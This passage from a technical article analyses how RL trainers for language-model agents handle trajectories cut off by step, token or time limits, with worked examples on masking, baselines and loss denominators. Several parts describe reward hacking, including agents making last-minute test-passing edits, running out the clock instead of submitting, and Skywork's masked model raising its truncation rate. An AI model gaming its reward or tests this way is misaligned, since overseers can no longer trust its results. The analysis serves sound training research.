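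Attempts can also get longer for reasons unrelated to the reward. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, a configuration error caused 98.3% of summaries of the full context to fail. The agents lost most of their history and repeated earlier work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. A length penalty would have penalized the longer attempts without restoring the lost history.

The trained model's persistence roughly tripled the length of its evaluation runs, from an average of 31.5 turns per task before reinforcement learning to 94.4 after. (The paper also gives an evaluation limit of 60 turns, which can't have applied to these results.) On six representative tasks that it failed to solve, the model took 164 to 473 turns before running out of time. Its success rate rose by about 20 percentage points on Terminal-Bench's medium tasks, but only from 30% to 33% on the hardest ones.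 Some of the extra turns were probably wasted, but these averages can't show whether the agent was looking for extra tests to pass or was stuck.

### When the agent knows how many steps remain

An agent that knows when the limit is coming can wait for it, while one that doesn't must allow for truncation at any step. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* tested this by training agents with and without the remaining time as an input. In its simplest example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for jumping into a trap, then loses 1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but an agent that doesn't know how many steps remain does best by never jumping.

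In another task, the agent drives a car behind a slow queue, nine places from the exit. Waiting in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to adjust their risk-taking to the time and distance left, while agents that couldn't see it learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position.

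The Hopper robot, given 300 steps and a view of the remaining time, also learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained extra distance, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward. A coding agent might similarly make a last-minute edit that passes the tests but leaves the code hard to maintain, although none of these experiments involved language models.

A language-model agent can often estimate how many steps remain without being told. Its earlier steps are usually in its context, so it can count them unless compaction has removed them, and if the limit never changes during training, it can learn roughly when an episode will end. Wall-clock limits are harder to anticipate because the agent may not know how much time has passed. It also can't predict *Maco-RL*'s early cutoff, which depends on how quickly other attempts finish.

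The table shows the behavior each rule favors in the two cases. These predictions are based on the incentives and assume that the agent has some idea of how good its work is.

| Rule | The agent knows the remaining steps | The agent doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the work at the cutoff | Experiment freely, then restore the best version before the last step | Keep a working version in place and avoid changes that would break it for long |
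| Zero for truncation | Submit by the last step, however poor the work | Submit when further work is no longer worth the risk of truncation |
| Penalty for truncation | Submit by the last step, so that the penalty never applies | Submit earlier, and with weaker evidence, as the penalty grows |
| Wrong submission worse than truncation | Work until the end, then submit only if the odds are good enough | Submit once the odds are good enough, and otherwise let the limit expire |
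| Reward for every step | Stay until the last step, then submit | Balance the reward for staying against the risk of losing an unsubmitted success |

The truncation penalty causes much less harm when the agent knows the limit. In the earlier calculation, an agent with a 10% chance of success submitted its guess because it had a 60% chance of truncation if it continued. If it can always submit on the last step, its chance of truncation falls to zero, and the penalty no longer pushes it to guess early.

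A policy that has learned the limit by counting steps may behave badly when the limit changes. Tang and colleagues set limits of 60 steps in training and 150 in evaluation. An agent that had learned in training to submit whatever it had at step 59 could do the same in evaluation, with 91 steps still available.

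## Why truncated trajectories are masked

Masking avoids having to choose a reward for unfinished work. In the running example, attempts 6, 7 and 8 would contribute nothing to the update, so training would neither encourage nor discourage any of their 300 steps. Researchers have adopted masking for different reasons in mathematics, coding and visual search, and some have tested it much more carefully than others.

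### Penalties for reasoning that ran too long

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and by default a response that reached the token limit also received a penalty. Yu and colleagues argued that the reasoning in a truncated response may be sound, so penalizing it for length alone adds noise to the reward and can make it harder for the model to learn which reasoning is valid.

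These penalties can have a large effect on the update. Suppose a model gives 16 responses to a problem, of which eight are correct, four are wrong and four are truncated. Each correct response receives a reward of 1 and each failure receives −1. The group mean is 0, so every failure has an advantage of −1. If the completed responses average 5,000 tokens and the truncated ones have 20,480, the maximum in DAPO's published settings, the truncated quarter of the responses contains 58% of the tokens. When the trainer averages the loss over all tokens, as the final version of DAPO does, more than half of the tokens in the update come from responses whose outcome is unknown.

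Overlong filtering masks these responses. Yu and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy and entropy during training with and without the filter. They measured accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Very low entropy means the model explores few alternatives, and very high entropy often comes with gibberish and repetition. They describe training with the filter as significantly more stable and more accurate, but give no figures for the two curves. In the plots' caption, they also credit "overlong reward shaping", a heading that covers both the filter and a gradual penalty for responses close to the limit.

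The paper gives figures for adding the techniques one at a time. The table compares these figures with later runs published by the developers of verl, the open-source training library that Yu and colleagues built their system on.

| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy in *DAPO* | Accuracy in verl's runs, without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36% | – |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38% | – |
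| + a gradual length penalty | 41% | 44% |
| + a loss averaged over tokens | 42% | 50% |
| + replacing groups that have no learning signal | 50% | 52% |

Filtering was the first addition, so the rise from 30% to 36% is the difference between GRPO with and without it. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so six points is about two problems. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces noise in the evaluation but not variation between training runs, and the table gives only one result for each method.

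Most of the later rows probably don't include filtering, although the plus signs also suggest that they do. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page of the library's documentation, most experiments in the paper, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it partly overlaps with the length penalty. Verl's own runs left filtering out entirely and did at least as well as the paper's at all three stages where both have results. The two sets of runs used different software versions and in one case different hardware, so the comparison is rough, but filtering was clearly not necessary for DAPO's final accuracy.

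Yu and colleagues also found that excessively long responses often contain gibberish or repeated words, and they began averaging the loss over tokens partly to penalize these more strongly. This suggests a reason to drop overlong filtering, which exempts the longest responses from any penalty, even when they are mostly gibberish.

### Tight and generous limits

How often a penalty is undeserved depends on the step limit. In the earlier calculation, a third of the truncated attempts would have succeeded. If a higher limit cuts off only 1% of the would-be successes and 10% of the would-be failures, and the overall success rate is still 60%, that share falls to about 13%. Masking then removes fewer undeserved penalties and mostly discards useful information about failures.

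In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested overlong filtering with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and its instruction-tuned counterpart, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems. They used the same software throughout and evaluated the models on six sets of mathematics problems. This makes it a better test of filtering than DAPO's table, although the results are again shown as curves without exact values.

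Filtering out truncated responses helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. To find out why, Liu and colleagues searched backwards from the end of each truncated response for repeated text. At the higher limit, more of the truncated responses were repetitive or showed no sign of ending, so the filter was mostly removing responses from which the model could learn little except that they were bad.

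Compared with training without the filter, filtering made responses longer at the 20,000-token limit but shorter at the 8,000-token limit. If filtering only removed a penalty on long responses, we would expect longer responses at both limits.

Changes in repetition may be part of the explanation. When Liu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model without filtering, a growing share of its truncated responses consisted of endless repetition. With filtering, this share fell significantly. They suggest that filtering helps the model distinguish a finished response from one that the limit cut off. However, the share would also fall if the model produced more truncated responses of other kinds, so the model may not have repeated itself less often.

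Liu and colleagues also found that weaker models sometimes gave the correct answer and then kept writing aimlessly until they reached the limit. The grader counted these responses as correct, so training without a filter would reinforce the aimless text along with the answer. This could make it harder for the model to learn when to stop.

Their recommended recipe omits overlong filtering and combines two other techniques. It outperformed DAPO in their tests on base models. They argue that filtering typically restricts small models' ability to write long and complex responses, but this is hard to reconcile with the longer responses they saw at 20,000 tokens. They also caution that their conclusions may not hold for models outside the Qwen3 family.

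It's unclear whether the pattern holds for agents. In mathematics, a response that is still going after 20,000 tokens is often stuck in a loop. But *SWE-Master* allowed its coding agent 150 turns, and about a quarter of the patches in its truncated trajectories resolved the issue. So a limit that is generous for most tasks can still cut off a good deal of useful work.

### Accidental passes in DeepSWE

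Together AI extended overlong filtering to agents when it trained DeepSWE with the Agentica project in July 2025. Its version, compact filtering, masks any trajectory that fills the context, reaches the step limit or exceeds a 20-minute timeout. Training started from Qwen3-32B, used only reinforcement learning on 4,500 coding tasks, and ran for six days on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each iteration included eight attempts at each of 64 tasks.

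The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% over 200 training steps. This increase doesn't measure the effect of compact filtering alone, because the training method also included six other changes to GRPO, such as raising the clipping limit and not dividing advantages by the standard deviation.

The direct evidence comes from a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which Together AI trained with and without compact filtering. Together AI reports that filtering prevents or delays reward collapse, in which the average reward falls sharply after a period of improvement. It shows the difference in a plot but doesn't quantify it. If filtering only delays collapse, the trainer gets more useful steps, but the cause of the collapse remains.

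Yu and colleagues were worried about undeserved penalties, whereas Together AI's explanation concerns undeserved rewards. For example, a coding agent might fix the bug in the first 10 steps, fail to detect that the patch is correct, and edit unrelated files until it reaches the limit. If the tests still pass, the attempt earns the full reward.

Suppose this happened in attempt 6 of the running example, which had a passing patch at step 100. If the attempt is graded at the cutoff, every step gets an advantage of +0.5. If the steps are of similar length, about 90% of the reinforcement goes to the edits that followed the fix. Those edits happened not to break anything, but as training makes such edits more common, they will presumably break more patches and lower the average reward.

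Masking attempt 6 prevents this. The agent can then earn a reward only by submitting, and Together AI argues that this encourages it to test its work more thoroughly before submitting.

However, this is an argument against rewarding unsubmitted work, and a trainer can avoid that without masking by counting every truncated attempt as a failure. Masking goes further because it also removes the penalties. The table shows how four possible rules would treat truncated attempts in a group with mixed results.

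| Rule for truncated attempts | If the patch passes the tests | If the patch fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the work at the cutoff | Encouraged | Discouraged |
| Count every attempt as a failure | Discouraged | Discouraged |
| Mask only attempts with passing patches | Ignored | Discouraged |
| Mask every attempt | Ignored | Ignored |

Together AI's explanation implies that its unfiltered run graded the work at the cutoff. Masking every truncated attempt removes both the accidental rewards and the penalties, so comparing the two runs can't show which change caused the improvement. A third run could separate the effects by masking only the truncated attempts whose patches passed. Comparing it with the unfiltered run would isolate the effect of the accidental rewards, and comparing it with full masking would isolate the effect of the penalties.

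Slow machines can also trigger the timeout. Together AI reports that running thousands of containers at once overloaded and eventually crashed the software that managed them, before it moved to a sturdier system. If slow or failing machines caused some of the timeouts in the Qwen3-14B runs, part of the benefit of masking may have come from removing infrastructure failures. A trainer could get that part of the benefit without masking attempts that ran out of steps.

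Together AI also credits compact filtering with changing how the agent worked. In one filtered run, the average response became shorter while the average number of steps rose, so the agent wrote less at each step. The finished agent often used about 2,000 tokens to think about the cause of a bug, but only 100 to 200 for simple actions such as searching a file.

Filtering may plausibly have contributed to this trend. An agent that writes less at each step can take more steps before it fills its context, and under compact filtering it gets no reward unless it submits before then. But Together AI doesn't show the same measurements for an unfiltered run. *SWE-Master*, which reached the opposite conclusion about masking, kept truncated trajectories in the update, and its average number of turns also rose during training. Longer attempts are therefore weak evidence that filtering caused the change.

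### Searches longer than the training limit

In visual search, the main reason for masking is to stop the agent from learning to give up early. *Mini-o3* (Lai, Li et al., 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about small details in large images. At each turn, the agent could zoom in on part of an image or give its final answer. Hard questions often required it to inspect several places and backtrack, but the paper limited training attempts to six turns and 32K tokens to save time.

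At the start of training, more than 20% of attempts exceeded a limit. Ordinary GRPO gave these attempts a reward of zero, which created an incentive to answer before the limit. This incentive is probably stronger in visual search than in coding, because a guess about an object's color is much more likely to be right than an untested patch.

Lai and colleagues compared training with and without masking the attempts that exceeded a limit. At test time, they let the agents take up to 32 turns. The table shows how many turns the agents' correct attempts took on the hardest set of questions.

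| Turns in a correct attempt | Trained without the mask | Trained with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 69.4% | 53.3% |
| 4–7 | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| 8–15 | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| 16–23 | 0% | 1.9% |
| 24–31 | 0% | 0.1% |

With the mask, 14.2% of correct attempts took at least eight turns, compared with 1.1% without it. These percentages cover only correct attempts, so they don't show how many more questions the agent solved or how many long searches failed. But the masked agent's accuracy kept rising as Lai and colleagues increased the test limit from four turns to 32. It reached 48.0% on the hardest questions, compared with 35.1% for DeepEyes, an earlier model of the same size.

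Masking can't have taught the agent to search for more than six turns, because no attempt of that length contributed to an update. That tendency probably came from the demonstrations that Lai and colleagues used before reinforcement learning. They wrote six examples by hand, had another model imitate them and kept about 6,000 attempts that reached a correct answer. When they tried reinforcement learning without the demonstrations, the agent gave short responses and took few turns. Masking seems to have kept reinforcement learning from suppressing the longer searches.

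Masking also allowed much faster training. Lai and colleagues report that lowering the training limit from 16 turns to six shortened a run from 10 days to about three, with a negligible effect on test accuracy. Without masking, such a low limit would have penalized more of the long searches they wanted to keep.

An agent trained with a mask may gain little from a higher limit at test time. When Together AI raised DeepSWE's maximum context from 16K to 128K tokens, the gain beyond 32K was at most two percentage points. The experiment varied tokens rather than steps and had no unmasked agent for comparison, but it suggests that the continued improvement in *Mini-o3* depends partly on the task.

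Demonstrations can also teach an agent to search badly. *PixelEyes* (2026) fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen3-VL, on the demonstrations from *Mini-o3*, and the model's accuracy on the same hard questions fell from 34.9% to 24.5%. The model repeatedly zoomed in on the same or overlapping areas until it ran out of turns. The experiment did not test masking, but if an agent entered reinforcement learning with this habit, masking would remove the attempts in which it ran out of turns, and the agent would get no penalty for them.

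*Video-o3* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2026) used the same kind of mask for an agent that answers questions about long videos by examining short segments. It also trained with a limit of six turns and allowed eight at test time. If the agent reached the test limit, the system prompted it to answer with the evidence it had. Raising the test limit from two turns to eight increased accuracy from 67.4% to 72.1% on MLVU, a long-video benchmark, and by smaller amounts on three others.

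These results are weak evidence about the mask's effect, because Zeng and colleagues didn't train a version without it. The agent also rarely searched beyond the training limit. Only 1.3% of test questions took more than six turns, so most of the improvement must have come from searches short enough to complete in training.

Zeng and colleagues also had to discourage unnecessary turns. A correct answer earned a bonus, which was larger if the agent had examined the right part of the video. Each turn beyond a reference count for the question reduced the bonus by 5%. Without this reduction, the number of turns grew, and the agent often reached the test limit before answering. The share of questions that took more than six turns rose from 1.3% to 4.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points on the four benchmarks they tested.

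The reduction affects only correct answers. An attempt that exceeds the limit earns no bonus to reduce, and the mask removes it from the update. The agent therefore gets no direct penalty for running out of turns. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, it ran out because it kept examining the wrong parts of a long video.

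## Applying the mask without losing the learning signal

Masking a truncated trajectory removes its own contribution to the update, but the trajectory can still affect the other attempts in its group. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the agent completed attempt $i$ and 0 if the limit truncated it. Leaving the clipping aside, the loss for a group of $G$ attempts is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{G} M_i\,(r_i - b)\sum_j m_{ij}\,\log \pi_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j}),$$

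where $m_{ij}$ is the token mask that removes tool outputs. The trainer still has to choose $b$ and $D$. The baseline $b$ can be the mean reward of all the attempts or of the completed ones only, and the denominator $D$ can count all the attempts or only the completed ones. A paper that reports masking truncated trajectories, without further detail, could therefore mean any of four different updates.

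### Whether masked attempts count in the baseline

In the running example, three attempts submitted correct patches, two submitted wrong ones and three were still going at step 100. The advantages in the table are calculated with a reward of 0 for the truncated attempts and are not divided by the standard deviation.

| | No mask | Mask after computing the baseline | Mask before computing the baseline |
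|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Attempts 1, 2, 3 (correct) | +0.625 | +0.625 | +0.4 |
| Attempts 4, 5 (wrong) | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.6 |
| Attempts 6, 7, 8 (truncated) | −0.375 | none | none |
| Sum of the advantages | 0 | +1.125 | 0 |

Masking after computing the baseline leaves the five completed attempts' advantages unchanged. It removes only the truncated attempts' negative advantages, which sum to −1.125, so the remaining advantages sum to +1.125. Masking before computing the baseline compares the completed attempts only with each other, so the update reinforces correct patches less and discourages wrong ones more.

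The two versions differ by the same amount, 0.225, for every completed attempt. If truncated attempts count as 0, this amount is always

$$\frac{n}{G}\,\bar r,$$

where $n$ is the number of masked attempts and $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the others. Here it is 3/8 × 0.6. The gap therefore grows with the truncation rate.

Whether the trainer masks truncated attempts before or after computing the baseline matters most when every completed attempt succeeds. Suppose three of eight attempts are correct and the step limit truncates the other five. If the trainer masks before computing the baseline, the baseline is 1, every advantage is 0 and the group provides no gradient. If the trainer masks afterwards, the baseline is 0.375 and each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.625. The agent then learns from the contrast between submitting a correct patch and running out of steps, even though the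 loss excludes the truncated attempts.

If the baseline includes masked attempts, their rewards still affect the advantages of the other attempts. For example, if the trainer grades the work at the cutoff, attempt 6's passing patch lowers the advantage of each correct submission to +0.5. A trainer who masks truncated attempts can therefore avoid scoring them only by also leaving them out of the baseline.

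### A direct comparison on mathematics problems

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares masking truncated responses before computing the baseline, masking them afterward and not masking them at all. The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on single-response problems, with 16 responses per problem and a limit of 8,000 tokens. That limit truncated about 40% of responses at the start of the project's main run with the same starting model.

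Masking before the baseline raised accuracy among completed responses. But the truncation rate rose steadily, and because a truncated response has no answer to grade, accuracy over all responses fell. The report describes this as a form of reward hacking. Masking after the baseline gave results between those of masking before it and not masking at all. Overall accuracy kept rising, and response length fell less than it did without a mask.

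When the model later had a limit of 32,000 tokens, which it rarely reached, the versions trained with each mask and the version trained without one all had the same accuracy on AIME 2024. The version without a mask needed fewer tokens, so the project left masking out of its final recipe. The report suggests that masking before computing the baseline may not have helped because more truncation left fewer responses to train on.

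This is the most direct evidence on the order of the two operations, and it shows that the order can determine whether overall training accuracy rises or falls. But it comes from one model, one tight limit and a task without tools.

### Side effects on entropy

A positive sum of advantages can also make the policy's outputs less varied. In a common setup, the software that generates the attempts samples only from the most likely tokens, but the trainer computes probabilities over all of them. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) show in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that adding a positive constant to every advantage then lowers the policy's entropy and adding a negative one raises it, although in theory a constant has no effect on average.

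In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which about 30% of responses reached. Masking these responses after computing the baseline made entropy fall. Counting them as failures made entropy rise, because long responses fail more often and each one contributes more tokens with a negative advantage. In a longer run that counted them as failures, accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to zero within 50 steps.

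The difference between the two rules almost disappeared when the generating software sampled from the model's full probabilities, or when the training software restricted its probabilities to the same likely tokens as the generating software. Anyone who sees entropy collapse after turning on a mask should therefore check for a mismatch between the sampling and training probabilities before blaming the mask.

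Wang and colleagues' formula implies that masking wouldn't have reversed the drift's direction if the baseline had excluded the masked responses. But excluding them removes only the part of the shift that masking causes. Suppose the two wrong attempts in the running example are twice as long as the three correct ones, and the loss weights every token equally. Masking before computing the baseline still leaves an average advantage of about −0.17 per token, even though the five attempts' advantages sum to zero.

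### A penalty that survives the mask

In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) keep masked attempts in the group statistics and give them a negative reward. They trained agents to answer questions by searching the web and reading pages, with 16 attempts per question and at most eight turns per attempt. Between 10% and 15% of attempts reached the turn or token limit without an answer. To make training more stable, the trainer masked every token in these attempts, but still included their rewards of −0.2 in the group's mean and standard deviation.

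A correctly formatted answer earned up to 1.2, depending on how much it overlapped with the reference answer, and 0 if there was no overlap. Even a useless answer with no overlap therefore scored higher than a truncated attempt. This means a group without a correct answer can reinforce its useless ones, as it can with an unmasked truncation penalty. If 14 of the 16 attempts give useless answers and two reach a limit, each useless answer has an advantage of about +0.38 after division by the standard deviation, and the mask removes the only negative advantages in the group.

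The problem goes away if the trainer masks before computing the baseline, or gives truncated attempts the same reward as wrong answers. In groups with some correct answers, the penalty has a much smaller effect, because the correct answers raise the mean well above zero.

Zeng, Li and colleagues masked only some of the attempts that ended without an answer. If the agent wrote a tool call in an invalid format, the system ended the attempt immediately, gave it the same −0.2 reward and kept it in the loss. They had first tried returning an error message and letting the agent continue, but after about 40 training steps their smaller model often collapsed into producing malformed calls. Whether an attempt with a reward of −0.2 directly affected the policy therefore depended on why it had ended.

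### What the loss is divided by

After masking, the trainer can divide the summed loss by all the attempts or only by the completed ones. *SynPlanResearch-R1* divides by all 16. *Video-o3*, the video agent described earlier, divides by the number of completed attempts. Zeng and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation over the whole group, then multiply each advantage by a completion mask:

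$$A_i' = M_i A_i, \qquad D = \sum_i M_i.$$

Here $M_i$ is 1 only if the attempt stayed within both the context limit and the turn limit. The two papers therefore treat the baseline the same way but the denominator differently.

Suppose the trainer in the running example applies the mask after computing the baseline. If $D$ counts all eight attempts, each correct patch has a weight of 0.625/8, or about 0.078, the same as without a mask. If $D$ counts only the five completed attempts, the weight rises to 0.625/5, or 0.125.

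With the larger denominator, masking makes the update smaller. *Selective Rollout* describes this effect for trajectories with zero advantage, which halve the gradient when they make up half the batch. The same arithmetic applies to masked trajectories. The effect on training is often weaker than this suggests, because most trainers use the Adam optimizer, which rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients. Adam largely cancels a constant reduction but adjusts only gradually when the truncation rate changes.

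Dividing by the number of completed attempts keeps the size of the update steadier but can give a single attempt a lot of weight. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight is correct and the limit truncates the other seven. If the trainer applies the mask after computing the baseline, the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.875, which is then divided by one because only one attempt was completed. If the other seven had submitted wrong patches instead, the same advantage would be divided by eight. The success therefore gets eight times as much weight when the other attempts run out of steps as when they finish and fail. Counting completed attempts over the whole batch instead of within each group can reduce this effect.

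Excluding truncated attempts from the denominator has a larger effect when a system divides by tokens instead of attempts, as many do, because truncated attempts are long. If each of the three truncated attempts in the running example contains twice as many model-written tokens as a completed one, the three account for six of every 11 tokens. Excluding them multiplies the weight of every remaining token by 2.2, compared with 1.6 when the trainer counts attempts.

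Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists four such settings for its training library. The last column of the table shows how a mask would interact with each.

| Setting | What the loss is divided by | Likely effect of masking |
|---|---|---|
| `grpo` | Each attempt's own length | The update shrinks if the average over attempts still includes the masked ones |
| `dr_grpo` | A constant close to the maximum length | The update shrinks as more attempts are masked |
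| `dapo`, the default | Active tokens in the whole batch | Completed attempts gain weight if masked tokens don't count as active |
| `bnpo` | Active tokens in the local batch | As for `dapo`, but the gain depends on which attempts share the local batch |

For the two token-based settings, the trainer needs to know whether the software counts active tokens before or after it applies the mask. The formulas can also divide by zero. *SynPlanResearch-R1* divides each attempt's loss by its number of unmasked tokens, which is zero for a masked attempt, and *Video-o3*'s denominator is zero when the limit truncates every attempt in a group. The code has to skip these cases to avoid invalid values that can spread to the whole update.

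### Groups with too few completed attempts

Masking truncated attempts can leave a group with no difference in rewards to learn from. If the trainer masks before computing the baseline, a group needs at least one correct and one wrong completed attempt to provide a learning signal. If the trainer masks afterwards and gives truncated attempts 0, the group needs at least one correct completed attempt and one that earned 0, whether wrong or truncated.

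The table shows the estimated share of eight-attempt groups that would still provide a signal, assuming that 60% of completed attempts succeed, every attempt has the same chance of truncation, and attempts are independent.

| Truncation rate | Masked before the baseline | Masked after the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 99% |
| 40% | 86% | 97% |
| 70% | 49% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 39% |

Real shares are probably lower. Some tasks are much harder than others, so attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Still, the calculation suggests that masking removes few groups when truncation is rare and many when most attempts are truncated. Masking after computing the baseline keeps more groups, but many of them contain only correct and truncated attempts. These groups can make successful behavior more likely but can't discourage mistakes.

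The trainer can replace groups that have no signal. *DAPO* does this by sampling more groups until the batch is full. The *DAPO* documentation for Swift, another training library, describes a setting that skips any group whose rewards are all the same. Its suggested configuration allows three rounds of resampling.

This check can miss groups that have no learning signal left after masking. In a group with three correct and five truncated attempts, the eight rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.48, so the group passes. But if the trainer masks the truncated attempts before computing the baseline, the three remaining rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero. To catch such groups, the check has to use only the rewards that enter the baseline.

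A trainer may also want to replace groups that have some signal but very few completed attempts. If only two attempts are completed, one correct and one wrong, masking the truncated attempts before computing the baseline sets it to 0.5, whether the agent usually solves the task or almost never does. Requiring a minimum number of completed attempts would avoid relying on such a rough estimate.

Resampling takes much more compute at high truncation rates. Under the assumptions in the table, a trainer who masks before computing the baseline would have to sample about two groups for every usable one at a truncation rate of 70%, and about 10 at a rate of 90%. The discarded attempts are also the ones that ran to the limit. Resampling also changes the mix of tasks, because groups on long tasks are the most likely to be replaced. Replacing individual truncated attempts, as *EmbodyAgent* does for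 some of its failures, keeps the task in the batch but favors short attempts at it.

### What libraries do under their masking flags

Unsloth's `mask_truncated_completions` flag, which is off by default, leaves truncated responses out of the loss. Unsloth builds on Hugging Face's TRL library, which computes each advantage from the mean and standard deviation of all $G$ rewards in the group, according to the *TRL documentation*. This suggests that the flag applies the mask after the baseline is computed, so truncated responses would still affect the other responses' advantages.

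Swift's `overlong_filter` flag also leaves truncated responses out of the loss, and the *DAPO* page likewise defines the advantage using all the rewards in the group. That page's suggested configuration turns on both the filter and the gradual length penalty, a combination that can have the same side effect as the penalty in *SynPlanResearch-R1*. A response that reaches the maximum length receives a penalty of −1, and if the baseline includes that penalty, completed responses look better by comparison, even when they are wrong.

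NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo* describes a function that masks whole samples by setting the loss multiplier to zero for any sample with a mask marker, then returns the number masked. This suits agents because the trainer can in principle mark an attempt for any stop reason. A flag that detects only responses at the token limit would miss an agent that ran out of steps before reaching that limit.

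rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example* provides a script for training with compact filtering, but the page doesn't explain how the filter treats the baseline or the denominator. Someone trying to reproduce DeepSWE's results would have to find both in the code.

A small test can show whether a library masks truncated attempts before or after it computes the baseline. The trainer can pass in a made-up group of three correct, two wrong and three truncated attempts, give the truncated ones a reward of 0, and add up the advantages of the five completed attempts. A sum of zero means the library masks first, and a positive sum means it masks afterwards. If doubling the length of the truncated attempts changes the loss, their tokens count in the denominator.

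### A run that masked most of its data

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, a book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes turning on `mask_truncated_completions` in a run where a large fraction of the responses were legitimately long and regularly reached the generation limit. The mask discarded most of the batch. The reward went flat, and the cause was not visible in the loss.

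Verma attributes the stall to too few attempts surviving in each group for their rewards to differ. This explanation fits best if his software applied the mask before computing the baseline, because truncated attempts that stay in the baseline can still provide contrast. If it applied the mask afterwards, the stall could have come from having few correct responses left to reinforce, or from a smaller update. He doesn't give the share of responses masked or the length limits, so we can't compare his run with the estimates above.

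He fixed this by raising the generation length so that the long responses could finish. The cause was a limit too low for the task, which the mask had been hiding. He recommends masking when truncation is abnormal and turning the mask off when ordinary reasoning often reaches the limit.

He also advises trainers to track what share of the batch each such setting removes. Swift logs the share of responses truncated by length limits as `completions/clipped_ratio`, which would have revealed the problem in a run like Verma's. An agent trainer needs the same figure for step limits and timeouts, along with the share of groups that still have a nonzero advantage after masking. The average reward spread within groups can look healthy if it includes the masked attempts, so it isn't a substitute.

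## What masking stops the policy from learning

Masking removes the penalty for running out of steps. The remaining attempts can then push the policy towards running out of steps more often, even though the update never reinforces a truncated attempt. How strongly they do this depends on the baseline.

### The gradient that remains

Consider a single task. Let $C$ be the set of completed trajectories, $P$ the probability that the agent completes an attempt, and $m$ the mean reward of completed attempts. If $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of a whole trajectory, the expected gradient after masking is

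$$g = \sum_{\tau \in C} \pi_\theta(\tau)\,(R(\tau) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

A probability multiplied by the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of the probability itself. The trainer treats the baseline $b$ as a fixed number, so the sum splits into two parts:

$$g = \nabla_\theta \sum_{\tau \in C} \pi_\theta(\tau) R(\tau) \;-\; b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{\tau \in C} \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

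The first sum equals $Pm$ and the second equals $P$. This gives

$$g = \nabla_\theta (Pm) - b\,\nabla_\theta P = P\,\nabla_\theta m + (m - b)\,\nabla_\theta P.$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, $Pm$ is the share of all attempts that end in a correct submission, so training should raise it. The term $-b\,\nabla_\theta P$ has the effect of subtracting $b$ from the reward of every completed attempt. Without a mask, $b$ is also subtracted from the reward of truncated attempts, and the effects cancel out on average, which is why subtracting a baseline is normally harmless. A mask removes the subtraction for truncated attempts only, so they become relatively attractive. Without a baseline, masking attempts with a reward of zero would change nothing, because they would contribute nothing to the gradient.

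If the baseline comes from completed attempts only, then $b = m$ and the gradient is $P\,\nabla_\theta m$. Training then maximizes the reward given completion, and the update has no separate term that favors completing the task.

If the baseline also includes truncated attempts, each with a score of $u$, then $b = Pm + (1-P)u$ and

$$m - b = (1-P)(m-u).$$

The table compares the weight on $\nabla_\theta P$, the push towards completion, using the running example's values of $m = 0.6$ and $u = 0$.

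| Treatment of truncated attempts | Weight on $\nabla_\theta P$ | 37.5% truncated | 5% truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | $m-u$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mask, with all attempts in the baseline | $(1-P)(m-u)$ | 0.225 | 0.03 |
| Mask, with only completed attempts in the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the baseline includes all attempts, the push towards completion is weak when truncation is rare and grows as truncation becomes more common. If the baseline includes only completed attempts, there is no push, however many attempts run out of steps. The web-search agents that Zeng and colleagues trained for *SynPlanResearch-R1* fall under the middle row. Their truncation rate was 10% to 15%, so the mask left the push at only 10% to 15% of its unmasked strength.

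The push reverses if completed attempts average less than $u$, which can happen when a wrong submission earns less than a truncated attempt. The rewards cause this reversal, and it also happens without a mask because $m-u$ is negative in this case.

### A stuck agent

The same algebra applies to a single decision. Suppose an agent in the running example can't find the bug, and its current patch has a 10% chance of passing the tests. It can submit the patch or keep issuing commands until it reaches step 100. Under GRPO, the baseline is 0.375 if the trainer counts truncated attempts as failures and 0.6 if it leaves them out. The table gives the average advantage of each choice.

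| Treatment of truncated attempts | Submit | Run to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | −0.275 | −0.375 |
| Mask, baseline 0.375 | −0.275 | 0 |
| Mask, baseline 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 |

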